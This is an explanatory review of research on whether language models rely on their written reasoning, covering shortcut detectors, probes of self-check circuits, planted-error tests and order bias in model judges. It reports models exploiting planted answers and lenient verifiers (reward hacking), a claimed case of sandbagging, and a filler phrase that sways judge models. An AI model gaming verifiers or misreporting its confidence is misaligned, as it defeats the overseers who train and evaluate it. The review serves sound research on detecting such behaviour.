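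Reading a trace isn't always enough to tell whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In one solution that otherwise looks ordinary, a model counting the ways to arrange seven books wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the answer planted in the prompt.

TRACE flags a response that scores above the original model's average. Wang and colleagues measured its success with F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. In one test, they gave a trained 3-billion-parameter model problems with and without the planted answers. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the written reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

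TRACE needs a verifier to score the early answers, and it has to sample several of them at each cut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* replaces this with a measure of how far the model has committed to any answer, right or wrong. After each step, the experimenters add the answer marker and look at the probabilities *p*ᵢ the model gives to every possible next token. Its commitment at that point is

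$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is the negative of the entropy, so it is highest when one token has nearly all the probability. The area under the commitment curve is the final score. Here are the F1 results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Planted shortcut | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | Commitment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is ..." | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
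| Maths: answer disguised as question number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Maths: verifier accepts multiples of 5 | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code: professor's answer | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code: solution placed before the question | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code: verifier accepts anything containing "2" | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

If half of the responses were exploits, flagging every response would score 0.67, so some of these results may be no better than that. The commitment score does well on most of the flaws that models learned to exploit in training, and it is 10 to 17 times faster than TRACE. But it considers only the first token of the answer, so a model that was sure the answer began with 3 but unsure of the remaining digits could look fully committed. The researchers also chose the flagging threshold using responses they had already labelled, which a developer looking for an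 unknown flaw would not have.

Asking the models how confident they were worked badly. They often reported less confidence when taking a shortcut, which the paper interprets as sandbagging (deliberately hiding what they could do). A simpler explanation is that the written steps didn't support the copied answer, so low confidence was reasonable.

Both methods detect early commitment, which can have causes other than exploiting a flaw. The shortcut responses in these experiments all depended on the hint or flaw, so the model had no legitimate way to be sure of those answers early. But a competent model would also be sure early of its answer to an ordinary easy question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long traces on easy problems can inflate their score, and that the method is unsuitable for tasks a model can solve without writing anything. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* distinguishes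 shortcuts from redundant reasoning, but its detection tests didn't measure whether the commitment score separates the two.

Wang and colleagues also found that traces revealed more about the shortcut when using it took some work. If the hint was an expression to evaluate, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and a language model reading the trace could detect the shortcut.

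### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model needs its trace also depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and tried to predict each model's final choice from partial traces in three ways:

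- **A probe**, which is a small classifier trained to predict the final choice from the model's internal activity so far.
- **Early answering.**
- **A reader**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text so far and could decline to predict.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and early answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the reader could name the answer. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe was right 88% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. Trained on random labels, it did no better than chance, so it was evidently extracting the answer from the model's activity rather than solving the questions itself.

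On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The probe's accuracy averaged 68%, which may be a little low because Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU, but early answering, which involves no training, showed the same gradual rise.

They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe and the reader improved over the trace. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means both improved at the same rate. GPT-OSS varied less between the two benchmarks, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

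On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its internal confidence never changed.

That is a good example of an idle trace but hardly of a shortcut, since knowing what a historical term means is the proper way to answer a question about it. Part of the gap between probe and reader also arises because the experimenters told the reader to ignore neutral discussion of the options and to decline when in doubt. A person who knew the answer and explained each option before naming one would produce a similar gap.

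The model doesn't always need the full trace to answer hard questions either. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond with half the tokens. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold also preserved 97% of the accuracy, with 68% fewer tokens.

### Backtracking and changes of belief

The same probes can test whether expressions such as "wait" are only for show. If they were, models should write them just as often when they are internally certain. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 MMLU traces. These traces had 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

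This is evidence that such moments are not just for show, though weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the measured rates differ by a factor of about two. Question difficulty might also explain part of the difference, if models have learned to write "wait" more often on questions that look hard.

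Written reconsiderations would be more convincing evidence of a change of belief if the two happened at about the same time, and sometimes they do. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe showed 90% confidence in the answer for Python 2. The probe switched to the right option at about the point where the model wrote that the two versions differ. Across all the traces, however, the timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in confidence as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration more often seemed to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the number of steps in the window and how large a shift had to be to count.

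### Following or ignoring an altered step

An experimenter can also put an error into a trace instead of cutting it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the text had influenced the result.

When Jia and Mu altered numbers in the written reasoning of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model followed the error 3.9% of the time on the easy word problems of GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Within MMLU, where every question has four options and the alterations were of the same kinds, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The same model can therefore depend on its written reasoning for some questions but not others.

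DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed errors much less often, at 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma's rates were 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the experiment did not test a version from before that training. Some of the BIG-Bench Hard rates are also too high because the scoring marked some right answers as wrong.

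Ignoring an altered step can be a sign of good reasoning. If an experimenter changes 23 × 7 = 161 to 23 × 7 = 163, a model that recalculates the product and continues with 161 has checked the step correctly. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the split depended heavily on the wording of their instructions to the model that labelled the responses. They accept that a model may ignore its written reasoning on easy tasks because it has a robust way to solve them internally.

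In Yu and colleagues' training experiments, discouraging this kind of resistance apparently made the model explore and correct itself less. One of their rewards favoured responses whose answers changed after someone inserted a mistake into the trace. Under this reward, the share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell to 12%, compared with 18% under the answer-only reward. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80% under the answer-only reward.

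### Scoring one step at a time

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tries to deal with redundancy directly. Its True-Thinking Score measures how much a single step *s* affects the model's confidence in its final answer, under two conditions:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\Big(\big|P_1(s) - P_1(s')\big| + \big|P_0(s) - P_0(s')\big|\Big)$$

*P* is the model's confidence in its final answer when the researchers make it answer right after the step, and *s*′ is an altered version of the step. The subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they have been altered too. The researchers alter a step by adding a random nonzero offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers.

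The part with intact earlier steps measures whether the step is necessary. A redundant check scores low on this part even if it is sound, because the earlier steps already support the answer. The part with altered earlier steps measures whether the step is enough for the model to reach the answer when the rest of the trace points to a different one.

Suppose the step is a check that works out 23 × 17 a second way. If the original calculation is intact, altering the check might lower the model's confidence only from 95% to 94%. If the original calculation has been altered, altering the check as well might lower confidence from 60% to 10%. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 ≈ 0.26, so the check counts as having an effect even though it wasn't necessary.

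This works only if the model depends on the text at all. A model that can work out 23 × 17 internally would stay at 95% in all four cases, so every step would score zero, even correct ones that match its internal calculation.

The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, compared with nearly 60% of those written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Most of these steps were ordinary calculations, though some were checks.

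One example suggests caution about the word "decorative". A model had simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result. Random offsets to the numbers in the check turned it into nonsense, changing a 1 to a 4 and squares to other powers. The model's confidence moved by less than one part in 100 billion, so the check counted as decorative. But a careful reader who had already simplified the expression would also ignore the garbled check.

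When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the reasoning steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The model could therefore mostly do without the low-scoring steps even as a group, which scores for single steps can't establish. Accuracy may have held up partly because later steps, which are more likely to state the answer, tended to score higher and so were kept.

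The researchers also trained Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and the paper's table shows that the average trace length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of about 33%. The paper describes the traces as 66% shorter, probably because the new ones were about two-thirds as long as the old ones. On GSM8K the cut was 20%.

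### Making a model use a check it ignored

The same paper tests whether changing a model's internal activity can change how much it relies on a step. The researchers averaged the activity on steps that scored 0.9 or more and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. Adding this difference to the activity on a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on it less.

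They found this direction using problems from one competition and tested it on others. One test used MATH problems on which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had ignored a step with altered numbers and answered correctly. Adding the direction made the answer wrong in 49.8% of cases, while a random change of the same size did so in 2.0%. The reverse test used problems on which the altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction corrected 69.2% of those answers, but a random change also corrected 30.2%, so this effect is less specific to the direction.

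The experimenters then studied cases where they had altered the earlier steps and the model ignored a correct check that followed, giving a wrong answer. At the most effective layer, adding the direction to the model's internal activity at the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. Every case began with a wrong answer, so some of the recoveries may have come from disturbing the model rather than from the check. The experimenters also created the conflict themselves, so the result doesn't show how often models ignore correct checks in ordinary use. But it does suggest that changing a model's internal activity can sometimes make it use a correct check that it would otherwise ignore.

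## How a self-check is computed inside the model

Researchers made a model use a check it had ignored by changing its internal activity, but those experiments don't show how a model tells a right answer from a wrong one without intervention. To find out, researchers look for the parts of the network that do the checking. The most detailed study of this kind is of a small model that learned a single number puzzle.

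### Heads, probes and ablation

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head giving some tokens much more weight than others. Feed-forward blocks then process the information at the current token.

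If a small classifier, called a probe, can predict something from the model's hidden state, such as whether an answer is right, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it. In ablation, researchers switch off a component and see what changes. If a behaviour disappears, the model needed that component for it, though it may have needed many others too.

### A model that labels its own attempts

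In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe to Qwen2.5-3B. (A different team wrote *ReasoningFlow*.) They trained the model on Countdown, a task that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number only once. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for following the required format.

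After training, the model always wrote its traces the same way, trying one combination after another and labelling each one. In the paper's example, it has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40:

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | True result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | (not 28) |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | (not 28) |
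| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | (this works) |

The model mistakenly wrote 10 for 40 − 14 in the first line, but the label is still right because neither 6 nor −10 is 28.

The rigid format makes the model's verdict easy to study because it always comes at the same place, where the model writes either "this" or "not". Lee and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the verdict from the hidden state just before that word. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers, though this may be less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "not" would be right for four of the five attempts above. But the direction the probes found does affect the verdict. When the researchers added it to the hidden state on a puzzle with a target of 46, the model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!"

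They then looked for feed-forward components that push in this direction. A feed-forward block adds together thousands of fixed vectors, in amounts that depend on the input. Some of the vectors they found promote words like "success" and "correctly". Setting 50 of these vectors per layer to zero made the model less sure of its correct solutions, but the paper gives three different figures for the effect. The probability of "this" falls from 0.98 to 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in a figure caption and 0.51 in the appendix. "This" remains the most likely word in each case, so the vectors can't be the whole check. The discrepancy matters because the model would still clearly favour the right verdict at 0.70 but barely favour it at 0.51.

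### Three heads that look back at the target

The target number is in the prompt, so the model could check an attempt by looking back at it. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just reached it. (An appendix gives the number of heads as 25.)

These heads were tested on 300 puzzles that the model had solved and labelled correctly. Switching them off whenever the model was about to write a label made it almost always reject its correct solutions and keep searching.

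To find a smaller set, the researchers ranked the heads by how strongly each one's weights would activate the "success" vectors, then switched them off one by one, leaving the earlier ones off. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, produced nearly the same result. It also sharply reduced the activity of most of the "success" vectors, often to near zero. The heads therefore seem to bring in information about the target that activates the vectors, and the vectors then make "this works" more likely.

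This is good evidence that the model needs some of these heads to recognise a correct answer in Countdown, but it is not a full account of how the model checks, and Lee and colleagues don't present it as one. Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 8, 12, 15 or 17 heads whose removal also stopped the model from recognising its solutions. One head in layer 17 appears in every set the paper lists, but the rest vary, which suggests that several heads have overlapping functions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the heads compare the two numbers or only fetch the target for a comparison that happens elsewhere, because removing them would leave the model with its most common verdict, "not", in either case.

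The same experiment had a weaker effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Lee and colleagues showed it five worked examples in the Countdown format and switched off 552 of its 1,920 heads, or a selected 351 of them. The model usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself, writing, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

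They take this as a hint of a larger verification circuit, in which other parts of the network can also do the check. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the second check used the same heads as the first. As the paper describes the procedure, the heads were off only when the model was about to write a label, so they may have been working again by the time it wrote "Wait".

### Is matching the target a shortcut?

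Comparing the result with the target is the right last step in Countdown, and any correct method has to include it. The check is not empty in the sense of claim (c), because its verdict depends on the target.

But the comparison tests only one of the three conditions for a valid solution. The arithmetic must also be right, and the model must use each number only once. Suppose the target is 28 and the model writes "40 + 14 − 20 = 28", where the true result is 34, or "14 + 14 = 28", which uses 14 twice. A model that only compared the last number with the target would label both "(this works)".

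Lee and colleagues ran their ablation only on puzzles that the model had solved correctly, so it couldn't show whether the model would catch a bad solution that ends in the right number. Two lines in the paper's appendix suggest that it might not. With the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, the model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is the solution, but miscalculated the result as 113 and wrote "(not 46)". The verdict matched the miscalculated result, and the model didn't redo the sum when it wrote the label. Later in the same trace, it tried 38 + 38 − 3, which uses 38 twice, and rejected it only because the result wasn't 46.

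So the model probably has a real but partial check. This check would be a shortcut if the model relied on it instead of the other two, and it would then fail whenever an attempt containing a mistake still reached the target. Such attempts are rare if the model usually calculates correctly and follows the rules while building each attempt, so comparing the result with the target could be reliable enough in training without being a complete test. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check scientific claims. These models tend to test the most salient condition and neglect the others. The paper suggests that most training tasks reward finding some supporting evidence, which gives models little practice at checking every condition.

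### Comparing digits instead of redoing the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test that is missing for Countdown. They studied four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, none trained to write long reasoning traces. The models read a short addition problem with a worked solution and judged whether the solution was valid. A typical solution computes 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes, "Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The problem doesn't give the correct sum, so a model can't look it up.

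When the experimenters changed only one of the two 13s to 16, the models often detected the error, with accuracy ranging from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its math version. When both numbers were 16, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%, and the other models also did very poorly. All of the models could do the addition, since they completed the equation correctly 100% of the time when asked to.

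The cause was a set of attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the two numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. In prompts where both numbers were wrong, they replaced the activity of six of these heads with activity from prompts where the numbers disagreed, which was enough to change the models' verdicts. Matching the numbers is a shortcut here because it replaces the addition that the task requires.

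Probes found the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Information moves up through the layers at a given token, so the sum arrived too late for that comparison to use. When the experimenters copied the hidden state from layer 22 into layer 1 at the next digit, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 points.

A reasoning trace may have a similar effect without any intervention. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" again before giving its verdict, the result is in the text, where the lowest layers can read it at every later token. This is a reason to expect that writing out the recalculation works better than only writing "let me check", although Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test it.

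### Catching errors that the prompt doesn't reveal

The closest study of this kind on reasoning models is *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then let the models continue. The prompt didn't include the right answer, so the models couldn't catch the mistake by comparing it with that answer.

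On GSM8K problems, the DeepSeek models corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6% of the time. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they carried it through to a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the right final answer. In one example, the conclusion in the trace is $20 and the final answer is $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in the trace more often, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of cases on a set of MATH problems.

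Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on newly written problems, which makes it less likely that the models had remembered the answers. The pattern also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models could recover using only the faulty trace, without going back to the question and solving it again. This is fairly strong evidence that the models can do more than match numbers.

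To find what differs inside a model when it recovers from a mistake, they averaged the hidden states over the final answers in these runs and subtracted the corresponding average for ordinary runs where the trace was right. The resulting direction, which they call the critique vector, promotes words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding it to the hidden states made models better at finding errors in other people's solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one test, and subtracting it made them worse. On the GSM8K problems with planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without intervention, nearly 90% with the vector added and just above 50% with it subtracted.

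The vector may partly encode a general tendency to judge solutions wrong, since adding it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct ones. But adding the vector helped the model find errors more than it hurt its recognition of correct solutions, so this tendency can't explain the whole effect.

Models recover from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report that, without planted errors, at most 1.9% of problems had a wrong trace followed by a right answer. That figure is low partly because most traces are right. Among only the wrong traces, the models gave the right answer in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and test. This is still far below the rates for planted errors, probably because a model that can solve a problem can easily spot a mistake it wouldn't have made, while its own mistakes reflect something it doesn't know.

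Writing "Wait" is separate from detecting an error. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces one case in which a model wrote the word while working on a number-base problem. The prediction depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also contributed. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) finds that an instruction discouraging reflection shifts the activity of R1-style models at an early stage and makes such words less likely. These results suggest that format, instructions and habit influence when "Wait" appears, though neither rules out a connection with real errors.

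### Hidden states that predict whether an answer is right

Without finding the components that produce it, researchers can also test whether a model has information about correctness. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces into sections that each ended with a candidate answer. They trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of its section. These probes differ from those in *Reasoning Theater*, which predicted the answer a model would choose, whether or not it was correct.

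The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Across six models and four datasets, every probe scored above 0.7 by the paper's summary, although one table gives 0.67 for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. That table also shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues moved this model's probes to other data:

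| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | |

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets but poorly from mathematics to logic. Surprisingly, the logic probe did quite well on mathematics, so the mathematics probes may have done poorly on logic partly because correctness on the logic questions is hard to read from this model at all. Probes trained on other datasets were also badly calibrated on AIME, where their predicted probabilities were off by 25 to 31 points on average. If the probes were reading a single, general signal of correctness, they should transfer better.

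Models don't make full use of the information that a probe can read from them. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the distilled Llama model as soon as its probe gave a candidate answer at least an 85% chance of being correct, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens on MATH and its accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%.

Some of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting hard problems, which a model more often gets wrong, rather than from detecting errors. Its accuracy was already about 65% a tenth of the way through a section, long before the answer appeared, compared with 79% at its peak.

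In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Within the same problem, it still gave wrong attempts from Qwen2.5-3B a higher error score on average. For the distilled model, wrong attempts scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant and only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

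Another of their tests suggests that much of the probe's signal is problem difficulty. They generated 12 solutions per problem and chose the one the probe rated highest. Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right this way, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have done much better.

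Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve answers by pushing hidden states away from the "error" direction, asking the model to retry, and replacing hidden states with ones from a correct attempt. None of these helped much, and some of the replacements ruined the output. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". This is slightly too strong, because a crude replacement can break a model whether or not the signal is causal. They report these interventions only for two ordinary Qwen models, so the results also don't support their claim that reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap between detecting and correcting errors. Phan and colleagues did change error correction in reasoning models, using a direction they found by a different method.

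*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) could predict from most attention heads whether a model would answer a problem correctly, but only a few heads were useful for changing its answers. Intervening on the most predictive heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. Intervening on heads chosen for their effect on the model's next word raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 16 points. This gain came from the model deriving answers it had previously just stated, not from activating a self-check.

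### What reinforcement learning changes

Some of the self-check mechanism exists before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five example Countdown traces, and it could then solve puzzles in the same format. As before, switching off the heads that attend to the target made the model reject nearly all its correct solutions, at least at first. Switching off the three heads from layer 17 had only a partial effect.

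Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the model already had and concentrated it in fewer heads. The results fit this, but they chose the three heads for their effect in the trained model, so those heads would probably have had a smaller effect in another model anyway. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separately supports an origin before reinforcement learning. In its synthetic tasks, models trained only to predict the next token came to register inconsistencies between steps, as shown by their greater uncertainty about what came next.

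Zhang and colleagues found that correctness was much harder to read from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than from the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that training on long traces strengthens the correctness signal. However, the distilled model learned by imitation, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the signal during RLVR. They used 13 saved versions of Olmo 2 1B, from update 200 to update 2,600, and tested them on GSM8K. The procedure was as follows:

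1. They took solutions that the model had got right and planted one mistake in an early step. They either added 3 to a number, swapped an operation such as plus for minus, or changed the scale of a result.
2. The model wrote the rest of the solution.
3. For each version of the model, they trained a probe to distinguish the hidden states in the altered solutions from those in the originals. The main test used a number in a later step that depended on the altered one.

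For the first kind of mistake, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, a range smaller than the measurement uncertainty. It was similarly flat for the other two kinds. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

A flat line could also mean that the method can't detect change. To rule this out, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early versions of the model from late ones, using unaltered solutions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the intermediate steps. Training evidently changed the hidden states where the model gives its answer, but changed them little where it does the arithmetic.

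This supports the view that RLVR changes what a model outputs more than how well it detects arithmetic mistakes internally. It agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that RLVR mostly improves first answers and adds little to later correction. But the support is limited. The earliest version studied had already had 200 updates, and without a comparison to the model before RLVR, the study can't show what changed at the start. The improvement over the rest of training was only 3.3 points, so there was little for an internal change to explain.

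A new probe for each version of the model shows only that the mistake remains equally easy to detect from outside. The model could still have learned to act on the same information more often. The experiment recorded whether the model repaired each planted mistake or carried it through to a wrong answer. If the repair rate rose while the probe results stayed flat, that would suggest training had taught the model to use a signal it already had.

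## Tests that change the order of options or the wording around them

Order tests need only a model's answers, whereas probes need its hidden states, which outsiders can't see for most commercial models. A researcher asks each question twice, the second time with the options reordered or an irrelevant phrase added, and counts how often the model's choice changes. Like the test that renamed the trains in rule induction, this keeps the content fixed, so a model that relies only on content should choose the same option both times.

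### Telling a preference from a guess

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose two models answer 160 questions with four options each, first with every right answer at A and then with every right answer at D. Both models know the answers to 80 questions. On the other 80, one model always picks D and the other guesses at random. On average, they would get these results:

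| | Picks D when unsure | Guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the answer at A | 80 | 100 |
| Right with the answer at D | 160 | 100 |
| Right only at A | 0 | 15 |
| Right only at D | 80 | 15 |

Both models are unstable, but only the first one's changes all go in one direction.

This works because the experimenter moved every right answer from A to D. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions and the options are shuffled at random, both models get about 100 right each time, with about 15 answers changing from right to wrong and about 15 from wrong to right. The letters they choose would still distinguish the two models, since the first would pick D about 100 times out of 160 and the guesser only about 40 times.

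### Reasoning models as judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two responses is better, sometimes to produce rewards for training. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how order affects such judgements. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that doesn't write a long trace first. They also compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each question had two responses, one of which human raters had preferred. This is how often the models agreed with the raters on two of the four datasets:

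| Model | Emerton, better response first | Emerton, better response second | Orca, better response first | Orca, better response second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% | 71% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | 61% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 65% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% | 73% | 69% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently favour the later option. DeepSeek-R1 did so on all four datasets, by 11 points on average. The distilled Llama did so on three of them, and its average was 5 points.

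DeepSeek-V3 favoured the later option by 34.5 points on average, and more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 on every dataset. On Emerton, the model must have picked the second response in both orders for at least 54% of the pairs. If training on reasoning had caused the preference, DeepSeek-R1 should show it more strongly. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's models share training data that encourages the preference. This could also explain why the distilled Llama, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, lost the original Llama's preference for the first response.

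The order of the options affected DeepSeek-R1 much less on factual questions with ten options. In chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% when the right answer came first and 91% when it came last. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% and 37%, and also did better with the right answer first in mathematics, history and psychology. DeepSeek-V3's bias toward later options therefore reversed when the task changed.

The distilled Llama's factual results are unreliable. Its starting accuracy in psychology was 9% in this test, about chance level, but 71% to 75% in the paper's other tests on the same subject.

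### A phrase that sounds like reflection

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that order mattered because models treat the first response as a draft and the second as the result of further thought, as in a reasoning trace, where early text is usually tentative and the conclusion comes last. To test this, they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The DeepSeek models then favoured the later response more strongly. Wang and colleagues call this "superficial reflection bias".

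The result shows that a phrase with no information about either response can shift a judgement. It's weaker evidence for the explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 again behaved much like DeepSeek-R1. The phrase also isn't quite neutral, since someone who wrote it after reading the first response would seem to doubt that response. An equally long sentence about something else would be a useful control.

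They also added false claims that most people preferred the worse response. On Emerton, accuracy fell from 73% to 37% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and from 70% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3. Across the four preference datasets and two pairs of related models, the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, although the paper says that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

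### Attempts to remove the bias

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: a prompt that warned against specific biases, a general instruction to check for bias, and five worked examples of unbiased judgement. The paper reports gains of up to 27 points, but those were for false claims about popular opinion. For position, the averages over the five models were:

| Remedy | Preference pairs, better response first | Preference pairs, better response second | Chemistry, right answer first | Chemistry, right answer last |
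|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 74% | 50% | 42% |
| Specific warning | 68% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| Instruction to check for bias | 69% | 78% | 52% | 42% |
| Worked examples | 65% | 69% | 45% | 41% |

A successful remedy would bring the two scores for each task closer together. The instruction to check for bias instead widened the difference on preference pairs from 4 points to 9. The worked examples halved the difference in chemistry, but only by lowering the models' scores, mostly when the right answer came first.

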